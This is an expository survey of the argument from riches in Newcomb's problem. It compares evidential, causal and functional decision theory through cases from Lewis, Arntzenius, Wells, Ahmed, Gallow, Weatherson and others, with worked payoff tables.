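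The argument uses averages because a single result could be luck. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who took one box and won a million, and Chloe, who took both and won a thousand. Chloe says she might have won $1,001,000, and asks whether that would have shown Erica to be irrational. Erica answers that they should imagine making the choice over and over. After enough rounds, each player's average winnings will almost certainly be close to her expected winnings. Erica adds that whatever is rational to choose once is rational to choose repeatedly.

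Concluding that taking both boxes is irrational requires the further premise that it is irrational to choose an option that foreseeably does worse on average. Two-boxers reject this premise. The averages compare two groups of people, but an agent facing the boxes wants to compare what she will get by taking one box with what she would get by taking both. In the blog post *Why ain'cha rich?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example where the two comparisons differ. People who fly first class are foreseeably richer on average than people who fly economy, but nobody should buy a first-class ticket in order to be rich. EDT doesn't recommend buying one either, so the example does not refute EDT, but it does show that steps 1 and 2 are not enough to establish that taking both boxes is irrational.

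### Rewards for predicted irrationality

Gibbard and Harper instead concluded from the one-boxers' wealth that irrational people will get rich if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards those he expects to act irrationally. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), adds that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, because the riches were "reserved for the irrational". Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the money is in place before anyone acts.

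Isaacs and Levinstein express the same reply in terms of rooms. Followers of CDT do better among people who walk into a room containing only $1,000, and also among people who walk into a room containing $1,001,000. Followers of EDT are richer overall because they tend to walk into rooms with more money, but a defender of CDT considers that difference in rooms irrelevant.

Chloe develops this reply into a rival test. In Gallow's version the predictor is right 90% of the time, so a habitual one-boxer can expect a full opaque box in 90% of rounds and a habitual two-boxer in 10%. The average winnings are:

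| | Taking one box | Taking both |
|---|---|---|
| In the rounds a one-boxer can expect | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| In the rounds a two-boxer can expect | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares the $900,000 she makes in her rounds with the $101,000 Chloe makes in hers. Chloe compares the acts within each row, where taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. Chloe concludes that a rational person creates the most wealth in the long run, given what is on offer, and is not simply whoever ends up with the most.

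Chloe's test can reject both acts when neither dominates. Suppose she must choose between a black door and a white door, and a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind the door he expects her not to choose. If she always chooses black, she averages $20, and white would have averaged $80 in those same rounds. The same holds with the colors swapped if she always chooses white. The test therefore rejects both doors, so Chloe has to revise it.

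Yudkowsky and Soares object to calling one-boxers irrational. They accept that someone can always invent a problem that rewards a bad theory, such as the theory that one should choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But we already know that the alphabetical theory gives bad advice in most other problems. Without such independent evidence, they argue, dismissing a new theory's success by saying that the problem rewards irrationality begs the question. They add that the predictor responds to the choice she predicts and not to the reasoning behind it, so they think the problem punishes two-boxers rather than rational agents.

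Two-boxers' reason for calling one-boxing irrational is again the dominance argument. Gibbard and Harper's moral, which explains why a rational person might end up poor, will therefore satisfy only those who already accept that argument.

### Why Lewis called it a standoff

Lewis asked whether one-boxers must at least accept the general claim that, whatever rationality turns out to be, a good enough predictor could ensure that the irrational get rich. He concluded, with regret, that they need not. If an agent expects to get a million if she does one act but not if she does the other, EDT counts the first act as rational for that reason. So nobody can be sure, when choosing, that the act EDT counts as irrational is the one that will make her rich.

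To prove this, Lewis imagines that the predictor changes his policy. He now fills the opaque box only if he predicts that the agent will make whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. If EDT counts neither as irrational, he leaves the box empty. The agent knows the policy and is practically certain that he has predicted correctly. There are three possibilities:

- EDT condemns taking one box. Then one-boxers get the million, so EDT recommends taking one box.
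- EDT condemns taking both. Then two-boxers get the million, so EDT recommends taking both.
- EDT is indifferent. Then the box is empty whatever she does, and EDT prefers taking both for the extra $1,000.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so the problem Lewis describes cannot exist. This defense does not work for CDT, because in the ordinary Newcomb problem, people who choose the act that is irrational according to CDT foreseeably end up rich.

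Someone might object that a follower of EDT can be sure of doing the rational thing. She would then infer that there is no million for her and take both boxes, so EDT would also have a case where irrational people get rich. Lewis replies that an agent who is still deliberating is not yet sure what she will do. If she gave zero probability to taking one box, her probability of a million conditional on taking one box would be undefined, and EDT could not compare the two acts.

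Two-boxers and one-boxers can therefore disagree about whether the one-boxers' millions prove anything without either side contradicting itself. Philosophers who agree that the argument ends in deadlock also have a more general reason. It seems fair to compare people's winnings only if their circumstances are alike in everything except their choices and whatever those choices make a difference to, and both sides can accept that rule. But defenders of CDT understand "make a difference" causally, so they count the contents of the opaque box as part of the circumstances. Those contents differ between most one-boxers and most two-boxers, so on this reading the comparison is unfair. Defenders of EDT may say that an act makes a difference to whatever it is evidence for, in which case the comparison is fair. The argument therefore works against CDT only for someone who has already rejected CDT's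 view of what a choice makes a difference to.

Schwarz reaches a similar verdict in discussing Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In his example, a host offers a five-star menu to guests who have endorsed CDT, and a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread to guests who have endorsed EDT. The CDT guests eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT, because the two groups did not face the same choice. Ahmed holds that two people face the same choice if they have the same information. Schwarz thinks that everything relevant outside their control must also be the same, including the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem. He admits that he has no argument for this view that doesn't beg the question, and thinks that Ahmed has none for his.

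People who have not yet taken a side may still find the averages persuasive, and Schwarz grants that the argument from averages is somewhat intuitive. But those people are relying on a judgement about who should be compared with whom, and they can't get that judgement from the record of winnings.

### The Yankees and the Red Sox

If average returns count against CDT in Newcomb's problem, they should count against EDT wherever its followers end up poorer. Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, describes such a case. Mary, who follows EDT, bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She is convinced that the Yankees will win 90% of them. Before each game she must choose one of two bets:

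| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Back the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Back the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Just before she bets, a perfect predictor of her choices and the games tells her whether she will win. If she is told she will lose, she would lose $2 by backing the Yankees but only $1 by backing the Red Sox. If she is told she will win, she would win $1 by backing the Yankees and $2 by backing the Red Sox. Either way, she backs the Red Sox. Her average return is 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70 per game.

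A follower of CDT reasons that his bet has no influence on the game. He still thinks the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning, so he bets on them whatever the predictor tells him, and he wins an average of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70. Anyone can foresee that he will do better than Mary.

This depends on Arntzenius's assumption, made in a note, that the follower of CDT has no opinion about which bet he will place. Suppose instead that he expects to back the Yankees and then hears that he will lose. He can infer that the Red Sox will win, so under CDT he should now back them. But once he expects to back the Red Sox, the same announcement implies that the Yankees will win. He is in the position of the man who met Death in Damascus, and it is no longer obvious that he will collect his 70 cents.

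Ahmed and Price argue that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages the returns over the wrong population of acts. Isaacs and Levinstein, who refer readers to this critique, also find it odd to have predictions about whether a bet will win. This does seem odd, because on hearing that she will win, Mary must be certain that whichever team she backs will win, although she also believes that her bet has no effect on the game. It is hard to see how she could believe both and still think that both bets are open to her.

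The objection about populations connects with a reply in Ahmed's book, which Schwarz reports. What is foreseeable, Ahmed argues, depends on the evidence the agent has when she chooses, and by then Mary has heard the announcement. Sorting the bets by announcement gives:

| | Told "you will win" | Told "you will lose" | Average over all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backs the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
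| Backs the Red Sox | +$2 | −$1 | −$0.70 |

People who back the Red Sox do better by $1 given either announcement, but they do worse overall because nine times out of ten they are told they will lose. Newcomb's problem has the same pattern with the sides exchanged, since there the defender of CDT insists on separating the results by whether the box is full or empty.

An evidentialist can point out that Mary knows which announcement she has heard, while the agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether the box is full. Schwarz accepts this but asks why we should sort the results according to the agent's evidence. Anyone who judges acts by their expected payoff, conditional on the act and given the agent's evidence, is already following EDT, so if the argument needs that standard, it assumes EDT.

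Arntzenius's example therefore works against anyone who appeals only to the overall record of who got rich. Ahmed can answer it by comparing only people with the same evidence, but then he can no longer present the record as neutral evidence against CDT. He needs the same restriction for Arntzenius's other example, Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. People who can see the million and still leave the $1,000 behind end up richer than followers of either theory, and Arntzenius calls them insane. Erica, whose views Gallow models on Ahmed's, also thinks they choose wrongly. She says they had different evidence from hers and so were making a different choice.

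### Paying for better news

Lewis objected that EDT recommends "managing the news", or choosing acts for what they indicate instead of what they bring about, and that it "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they think Newcomb's problem is a poor illustration because FDT also recommends taking one box, though not for the sake of good news. Ian Wells has a complicated case in which a follower of EDT is certain to end up poorer than a follower of CDT, but Isaacs and Levinstein doubt that the two agents face the same problem. They offer their own case, which doesn't require a strange predictor.

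John's captors have secretly tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, they will release him unharmed, and if it landed tails, they will torture him. First he goes through two rounds, and in each he sees a light. If the coin landed heads, each light is green with 90% probability and red with 10%. If it landed tails, the probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

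Paying cannot help him, since the coin has already landed. But if he is someone who pays, a red light is weaker evidence of tails, because he might have rigged it himself in the previous round. Under EDT, he should therefore pay.

The exact probabilities depend on how he should reason about which round he is in, and philosophers disagree about that. So Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin, which decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim or the other way round. John can then never have the same experience twice. Suppose he sees a dim red light. If he doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he pays, it is about 0.867. Their figures imply the following averages for 2,000 prisoners who always pay and 2,000 who never do, with half of each group getting tails:

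| | Tails: see a dim red light | Heads: see a dim red light | Share of those prisoners who face torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 945 of 1,000 | 145 of 1,000 | 86.7% |
| Never pay | 900 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 90% |

In each group, the captors torture 1,000 of the 2,000 prisoners. Those who pay just see more red lights, so each light is less alarming. Isaacs and Levinstein compare them to someone with migraines who pays a company for extra false alarms so that each warning is less worrying. Even EDT would not recommend buying the false alarms in advance, because they don't change the risk of a migraine. John pays because paying now is evidence that he also paid earlier.

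This lets Isaacs and Levinstein use Ahmed and Price's argument against EDT. People who don't pay foreseeably get a higher average return than people who do, so EDT commits John to the foreseeably worse option. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the argument depends on the choice John actually makes, not on any desire he can feel beforehand.

An evidentialist could respond as Ahmed did to the baseball case, by comparing only people with the same evidence. Among prisoners who see a dim red light, those who pay do face torture less often. But this restriction looks much worse here than in the baseball case. The payers' percentage is lower partly because paying adds prisoners who got heads to the group, and paying spares nobody from torture. If this is what "foreseeably does better" means, an agent can have a reason to choose the foreseeably better option even though choosing it makes nobody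 better off. The case is strong evidence against that way of comparing results. It is weaker evidence for two-boxing, since CDT and FDT agree that John should keep his dollar.

### A predictor that somebody could build

The argument about riches may owe some of its appeal to the mystery of how the predictor works. Neal tries to remove the mystery by describing a predictor that an experimenter with plenty of money and few scruples could build today. The experimenter sorts people into categories by ordinary attributes, such as their height, where they were born and whether they have taken a philosophy course. He puts a sample of people from each category through a fake Newcomb problem, with faked evidence of the predictor's accuracy, to find out how often they take one box. He adjusts the accuracy he advertises until it matches what he can achieve with the data, and then runs the problem for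 real. Participants must not know enough about the method to work out what is in the box. For instance, the categories might depend on genes, so that participants don't know which one they belong to.

An experiment from 1992 suggests that such predictions are possible. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program, which was in fact fictitious, had predicted their choice in a Newcomb problem from their earlier answers to other questions. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on those answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky picked the rule using the same 40 people.

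In one of Neal's numerical examples there are two categories. The smaller contains 20% of the population, and 55% of its members take one box. The larger contains the other 80%, and only 5% of its members do. If the predictor always predicts one-boxing for the smaller category, and does so at random 13.9% of the time for the larger, he is right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. With the usual prizes, the average winnings are approximately:

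| | Smaller category | Larger category | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | $1,000,000 | $139,000 | $770,000 |
| Two-boxers | $1,001,000 | $140,000 | $231,000 |

Ahmed and Price's premise about average returns is true here, since one-boxers average $539,000 more than two-boxers. Yet within each category, two-boxers average $1,000 more. One-boxers are richer overall because about 73% of them belong to the favoured category, compared with about 11% of two-boxers, and taking only one box doesn't change a person's category.

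Neal likens this to the smoking lesion. If someone asks a smoker with cancer why she is dying if she is so smart, she can answer that she has the lesion, through no fault of her own. A two-boxer can similarly say that she was in the wrong category. An evidentialist will answer that the two-boxer didn't know her category and that her choice was evidence of it, and Neal designs the problem so that both are true. But the averages seem less like evidence of a mistake on her part once one can see how they come about.

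Neal also describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the premise about average returns is false. The predictor estimates whether most people in the population would take one box, and fills every opaque box if they would and none if they would not. Participants know, say, that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which choice it is. Someone who starts out with no idea which it is, and who considers herself typical, should then be 80% confident that the majority chooses as she does. By EDT's formula, taking one box is worth $800,000 to her and taking both is worth $201,000, so EDT recommends one box. But the opaque boxes are either all full or all empty, so two-boxers always end up $1,000 richer than one-boxers, and the argument that one-boxers get richer can't be used against them.

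An evidentialist could restore the premise by averaging over many towns, half with a one-boxing majority and half with a two-boxing majority. One-boxers would then average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers would live in towns where every box was full. But to use these figures against a two-boxer, the evidentialist has to compare her mainly with people in other towns, and the two-boxer can reply that she did better than every one-boxer in her own town.

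## Whether the agents compared had the same opportunities

On a refined version of the test by riches, one decision theory is better than another if its followers end up richer when both groups have the same opportunities. A two-boxer who compares herself only with people in her own town is using this version. Schwarz's dinner example shows why the refinement is needed. The host gives the better menu to guests who endorse CDT, so they have better opportunities than the other guests.

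The host rewards people for the theory they endorse, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds to what he expects them to choose. *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (Wells 2019) describes a case closer to Newcomb's, called Bluecomb. The boxes and prizes are the usual ones, but a reliable observer fills the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue nearly always gets $1,000,000, and Green nearly always gets $1,000. Yet Blue gives up $1,000 each month and gains nothing by it, while Green could not have done better. Even EDT recommends taking both boxes here, because an agent who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about it from her choice.

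Wells treats the one-boxers' argument as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT get richer in Newcomb's problem, and one-boxers say the best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice. The same inference would go wrong in Bluecomb, where eye colour explains the gap in wealth. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and fills the box for people with a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Wells thinks the neural property then explains the gap, as eye colour does in Bluecomb.

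An evidentialist can point out that Blue knows her eye colour before she chooses, but the agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether she has the neural property, and her choice is evidence about it. So the analogy works only for someone who already thinks that the agent's lack of control over the property matters and her ignorance of it does not.

Wells still thinks that wealth can be a sign of rationality. In his Coin Toss case, a box holds a cheque for $6,000 if a fair coin landed heads and an invoice for $4,000 if it landed tails. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Watson always takes it for free and gains $1,000 on average, while Dudley always pays and loses $2,000 on average. Both have the same odds and the same options, so Dudley does worse on average only because of his choices.

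### What has to be equal

Both sides in Newcomb's problem can accept the refined test, because they disagree about what has to be equal. The table assumes a predictor who is right 90% of the time.

| What the agents must share | What they get | Who does better |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of the opaque box | two-boxers get $1,001,000 and one-boxers $1,000,000 if it is full; $1,000 and $0 if it is empty | two-boxers, by $1,000 |
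| Their evidence when they choose | one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000 | one-boxers, by $799,000 |
| Their probability, once they have decided, that the box is full | one-boxers think it 90% likely and two-boxers 10%, so they never face the same choice | nobody |

Schwarz wants the boxes' contents to be equal for the agents compared. Wells does too, and asks for equal "circumstances", meaning what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis. Ahmed wants equal evidence. In Gallow's dialogue, the one-boxer Erica says that two people make the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. If she means all their probabilities, she and the two-boxer Chloe did not make the same choice, since by the end Erica expected a full box and Chloe an empty one. For them to have made the same choice, as Erica wants, she has to mean that they agree about how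 likely a full box is *given* each act.

Schwarz mentions another way of grouping situations, which favors FDT. When both boxes are transparent, someone who sees a million and someone who sees an empty box face different contents and have different evidence. A defender of FDT still counts them as being in the same type of situation, and followers of FDT do best when situations are grouped this way. Schwarz isn't sure how defenders of FDT would decide in general which situations are of the same type.

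Holding the contents equal also has a drawback, which Erica brings up in discussing another game. Suppose someone takes one box in a share q of the rounds, and the predictor is right 90% of the time about each act. The opaque box is then full in 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) of the rounds. This equals 0.9 only if she always takes one box. A two-boxer could find the box full that often only if the predictor were wrong about her nine times out of ten. Erica thinks it unfair to compare a predictable person with an unpredictable one, and Chloe thinks it unfair to compare people who have different amounts of money in front of them, so no comparison between a habitual one-boxer and a habitual two-boxer can satisfy them both.

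### Whether two-boxers could have had the million

In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) questions whether two-boxers lacked the opportunity to get rich. He borrows a kind of example from Harry Frankfurt's work on moral responsibility. A neurosurgeon, Black, wants Jones to vote for Obama and has put a chip in Jones's brain. If the chip detects a pattern that always comes before a decision to vote for McCain, Black will make Jones vote for Obama. Jones votes for Obama of his own accord, so Black does nothing. Philosophers who use such cases usually say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

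In Ahmed's version, Jones chooses between two buttons, M and O. O pays $1,000 and M pays nothing. But Black wants everybody who presses M to get $1,000,000. If the chip detects the pattern that always comes before a decision to press M, Black reprograms the machine so that M pays $1,000,000 and O pays $1,001,000. Jones knows all this. The pattern never appears, and he presses O and collects $1,000.

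This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M corresponds to taking one box. Ahmed argues as follows:

1. Jones had an opportunity to press M, since Black did nothing to stop him.
2. Jones had no opportunity to press M without getting $1,000,000, since Black was set to prevent that.
3. So Jones had an opportunity to get $1,000,000.

A defender of CDT will reject the second step. By the time Jones chose, the chip had detected nothing and Black had left the machine alone, so if Jones had pressed M at that point he would have got nothing. Ahmed concedes that this is correct in one sense of "opportunity". But in that sense the other Jones could have voted for McCain, because Black was not interfering with him either. Two-boxers can therefore keep their defence if they give up the usual description of Frankfurt's cases, which seems a small concession for anyone with no stake in the debate about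 free will.

Ahmed also doubts that lacking an opportunity in the two-boxers' sense is a good enough excuse. He cites a case from the philosopher William MacAskill in which the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Ahmed is inclined to blame anyone who takes both. Many readers will feel the same, though a two-boxer can say that taking the gum doesn't cause any child to die, since the wish is already either in the box or not. Ahmed doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

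### Wells's coin and light

To use the test against EDT, Wells needs a case in which everybody has the same opportunities but the two theories lead to different results. He first considers a case in which the agent can either look inside the opaque box before she chooses or pay a fee to choose without looking. A follower of EDT who looks will take both boxes whatever she sees. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, she would therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look. Paying to avoid looking is strange, but for any smaller fee she still ends up richer on average than a follower of CDT, so the case doesn't show that EDT makes people poor.

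Wells then combines Newcomb's problem with Coin Toss:

1. A fair coin decides whether the box holds the $6,000 cheque or the $4,000 invoice.
2. A predictor predicts whether the agent will buy the box.
3. If the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, he turns a light on. If it holds the invoice and he expects her to buy, he turns the light off. Otherwise he tosses another coin to decide.
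4. The agent either looks at the light, which costs nothing, or pays $2,000 to go ahead without looking.
5. She either buys the box for $3,000 or takes it for free.

A follower of CDT takes the box for free whether the light is on or off, because buying it would leave her $3,000 worse off whatever is in it. She has no reason to pay the $2,000, and she averages 0.5 × $6,000 − 0.5 × $4,000 = $1,000.

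A follower of EDT who sees the light reasons differently. For simplicity, we can assume that the predictor is perfect. If the light is on and she buys, he must have expected her to buy, and then the light comes on only if the box holds the cheque. So if she buys, she is certain to gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is only two in three, so her expected gain is ⅔ × $6,000 − ⅓ × $4,000, or about $2,667. She therefore buys, because $3,000 is more.

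If the light is off and she takes the box for free, it certainly holds the invoice, so she loses $4,000. If she buys the box, she has one chance in three of a cheque, so buying is worth ⅓ × $3,000 − ⅔ × $7,000, or about −$3,667. That is the smaller expected loss, so she buys again.

Before she has seen the light, though, her choice gives her no evidence about the coin, so buying is worth −$2,000 to her and taking the box for free is worth $1,000. She can foresee that she will buy if she looks. If she pays the $2,000 and doesn't look, she will take the box for free and average −$1,000. That is better than −$2,000, so she pays.

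| | Light on | Light off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks, then buys | +$3,000, in 25% of rounds | −$3,667, in 75% | −$2,000 |
| Looks, then takes the box for free | +$2,667, in 75% of rounds | −$4,000, in 25% | +$1,000 |
| Pays not to look, then takes the box for free | not seen | not seen | −$1,000 |

The first two rows have the same pattern as Arntzenius's baseball bets. Buyers do better than non-buyers under either signal from the light, but worse overall, because they see the bad signal more often. Wells's case avoids a weakness of Arntzenius's, in which a follower of CDT who hears that she will lose cannot settle on a team. In Wells's case, taking the box for free is the dominant act, so CDT's advice stays the same however she expects to choose. Wells gets the same choices with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Wells also shows that in the baseball case a follower of CDT,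 too, would pay a small fee to silence the predictor if she could, and would end up no richer than a follower of EDT.

One objection is that the follower of EDT loses money only because she can't commit in advance to look at the light and then take the box for free. She would commit if she could. Wells replies that the follower of CDT can't commit either and still makes money, so the inability to commit cannot explain why the follower of EDT does worse.

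### Different expectations of a later self

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has found a case where followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT despite having the same opportunities. As Weatherson explains the objection, the two agents are already in different positions at the first stage. One knows that she will follow EDT when she sees the light, and the other knows that she will follow CDT. If they refuse to pay, the first loses $2,000 on average and the second gains $1,000 on average. Weatherson adds that a follower of CDT would also pay if she thought she would become a follower of EDT before the second stage. Isaacs and Levinstein side with Ahmed.

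Ahmed also argues that Wells's example can give rise to four different decision problems. In each, followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT, though usually with better opportunities. The figures for people who have looked at the light fit this description. When it is on, buyers average $333 more than people who take the box for free, but every buyer who sees it on has a cheque in her box. Ahmed also gives his own counterexample, in which followers of CDT do worse than followers of EDT despite having the same opportunities.

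Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the test is meant to evaluate. If we impose a theory on a whole population and measure the result, as Sjölander does, everything that followers of EDT go on to do counts as an effect of EDT. Their later purchases are then part of the test, and Wells's comparison is fair. But if the test is meant to evaluate a single choice at the first stage, what the agent will do later is part of her situation. The two agents then differ in more than their choice, as Ahmed maintains.

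Weatherson answers that Ahmed's complaint would also undo the original argument from riches. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT expects to take both boxes and so believes that the opaque box is empty, while a follower of EDT expects to take only the opaque box and so believes that it is full. If it is unfair to compare people with different beliefs about what they will do, it is also unfair to criticize the two-boxer for ending up with less money than the one-boxer.

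An evidentialist might try to distinguish the two cases. In Newcomb's problem, the agents disagree only about the act they are now choosing, and they could have started out equally unsure about it. In Wells's problem, they disagree about a later act that the present choice does not directly settle. This difference is real, but it doesn't explain why the first kind of disagreement should be harmless. The obvious explanation, which a defender of CDT won't accept, is that an agent may treat her present choice as evidence about her situation and count that evidence in the choice's favour.

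Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT should stop appealing to riches. Wells goes further and concludes that his own argument from riches refutes EDT.

### Wealth and wealth creation

Chloe also begins by asking for equal opportunities, and most of Gallow's dialogue is about her difficulty in saying what they are. Erica doesn't have this difficulty. She imagines a long run in which each person always makes the same choice, so the frequency with which the opaque box is full roughly matches the probability that it is full given that choice. This long run favours EDT because EDT's formula uses those same conditional probabilities.

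Chloe would rather use Lewis's formula, in which the probability of a full box is the same for both acts. Erica asks which probability she means, since it changes as Chloe leans towards one act or the other. Chloe first answered that she would use the probability she has once she has chosen, but that led her to reject both the black door and the white one. So she turns to a familiar form of CDT that Brian Skyrms and James Joyce have developed. On this view, an agent keeps adjusting her inclinations until she reaches an equilibrium, where she has no reason to lean further either way.

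Erica tests this on a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if a predictor who is right 90% of the time expected the player to take Y, and is otherwise empty. The equilibrium is to take X with probability 7/8, because X then contains the money 20% of the time and is worth $20 on average, the same as Y. But when the player actually takes X, it contains the money only 10% of the time, so a player who follows the equilibrium averages only 7/8 × $10 + 1/8 × $20 = $11.25. Erica takes Y every time and gets $20.

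Chloe claims that she did as well as anybody could have in her own rounds. This is false, since she would have made $20 by always taking Y. Her claim would be true if the predictor couldn't foresee which envelope she would end up taking, but she knows that he can.

At this point Chloe gives up looking for a single long run in which everybody can compete on equal terms. She lets each person have her own long run, with whatever riches it contains, and asks how much that person's choices *added*. For a choice between an act a and an alternative b, the wealth that a creates is

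W(a) = Σ P(k | a) × [U(a, k) − U(b, k)]

Here k ranges over the things the agent can't affect, such as where the money is. The agent should choose the act that creates more wealth, or destroys less. The formula's weights depend on the act, as in EDT, but the part in brackets compares the two acts while holding k fixed, as CDT does.

In the envelope game it gives these results:

| | Average received | What the other envelope would have paid in the same rounds | Wealth created |
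|---|---|---|---|
| Take X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Take Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

Both choices destroy wealth, but taking X destroys less, so Chloe should take X even though Erica ends up with twice as much. In the door game each choice destroys $60, so either is permissible. In Newcomb's problem taking both boxes creates $1,000 and taking one destroys $1,000. Weatherson had this view in mind when he put Gallow among those who compare the sums of the rows, because the two methods agree when the predictor is almost infallible.

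Erica sees no reason to care about wealth created in this sense rather than how much money each person ends up with. Chloe answers that nobody judges an investor by the size of a fortune he mostly inherited. Erica then proposes measuring how much a person's fortune changes when they choose. By that measure, Erica gains $1,000,000 and Chloe gains $1,000.

Chloe replies with a variant in which any money from the opaque box goes into the player's bank account the day before. Erica would then gain nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind, while Chloe would gain $1,000 by taking it. They agree that the variant is the same as the original in every way that matters. Chloe concludes that we should compare what a person gets with what she would have got by choosing otherwise.

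An evidentialist can reject this last step, because Chloe works out what a person "would have got" by holding the contents of the box fixed. Erica admits that leaving the $1,000 did not cause the million to be there, and even that the predictor could have made all his predictions before the first round. But she thinks her choice deserves credit for the million because it was evidence that the million was there. By her accounting, taking one box brings in an average of $900,000 and taking both would have brought in $101,000, so taking one box creates $799,000.

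## When neither theory does at least as well in every problem

Suppose Chloe conceded to Erica that each theory should be scored by its followers' average winnings. EDT would then beat CDT in Newcomb's problem, but CDT might beat EDT in another. As Weatherson notes, a win in one problem means little unless the losing theory never wins in any other.

Theory A dominates theory B over a stated class of problems if A does at least as well as B in every problem in the class and better in at least one. (This differs from act dominance, the principle behind two-boxing, which is a relation between two acts in a single problem.) Theory dominance only requires comparing the theories' scores within each problem, so we don't need to know how $1,000 in one problem compares with a happy life in another.

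The drawback of theory dominance is that it gives only a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. If each of two theories does better than the other in some problem, neither dominates and they remain unranked. This differs from a tie because a small improvement to one of two tied theories would put it ahead, but a small improvement to one of two unranked theories would usually leave them unranked.

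### The coins-and-signals game

Weatherson describes a game in which EDT does worse than some versions of CDT. The players are a human, Chooser, and a Demon who is extremely good at predicting her. A fair coin lands, and only Chooser sees it. She then announces "Up" or "Down". The Demon hears this and guesses how the coin landed, trying to be right. Chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

| Coin | Chooser's act | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
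|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Before the game, the Demon predicts what Chooser will do if the coin lands heads and what she will do if it lands tails. If her announcement then gives the Demon no information about how the coin landed, or contradicts the prediction, the Demon tosses another coin to decide what to guess.

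On heads, every theory recommends Up, which pays at least 40, while Down pays nothing. On tails, the payoffs depend on the prediction:

- If the Demon predicted Up on tails as well, it guesses at random whatever she does. Up is then worth the average of 40 and 28, which is 34. Down is worth the average of 0 and 44, which is 22.
- If the Demon predicted Down on tails, it takes Up as a sign of heads and Down as a sign of tails. Up then pays 40 and Down pays 44.

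Causal decision theorists divide into four groups over these figures. EDT recommends Down, so someone who follows it gives the coin away every time. She gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42.

Gallow's theory recommends Up. Someone who follows it says "Up" however the coin lands, so the Demon learns nothing and has to guess. The follower gets 40, 400, 40 or 28 with equal probability, an average of 127.

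The follower of EDT does better on tails, with 44 against an average of 34. She does worse on heads, where both followers say "Up", because the Demon can tell from her announcement that the coin landed heads. The follower of Gallow's theory averages 220 on heads because of the 400 payoff.

Weatherson then replaces the 400 with a variable x. Gallow's follower now averages (108 + x) ÷ 4, and the follower of EDT still averages 42, so EDT's follower does better if x is below 60. But neither theory's advice changes as long as x is above zero, because Up is better anyway on heads, and x is no longer a possible payoff on tails. So x determines which theory makes its followers richer, even though it is irrelevant to the only choice the theories disagree about. Weatherson concludes that the argument from riches measures which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset, which neither theory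 treats as relevant once the coin has landed.

Not every version of CDT beats EDT in this game, since Arntzenius and Gustafsson's causal theories also recommend Down and average 42. But those theories beat EDT in Wells's game with the coin and the light, where taking the box for free is the dominant act. So if theories are scored by average winnings, EDT and these versions of CDT each win in some game.

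### Paying a truthful blackmailer

Yudkowsky and Soares use a simpler case against EDT, called XOR blackmail. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two".) A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

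- She has no termites and will pay.
- She has termites and will not pay.

She receives the letter, which explains all this. Given the letter, she has termites if and only if she refuses to pay, so EDT recommends paying. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, because paying has no effect on whether she has termites.

Suppose the predictor is infallible and one house in a hundred has termites. The results for 100 homeowners who would pay and 100 who would refuse are:

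| | Letters received | Average loss among those who receive one | Average loss among all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 99 | $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Would refuse | 1 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Payers are worse off overall, since each group has one infested house and the payers have also sent the blackmailer $99,000. They look much better off if we count only people who receive the letter. The tickle defence doesn't help, since a follower of EDT would pay even if she knew her own desires perfectly.

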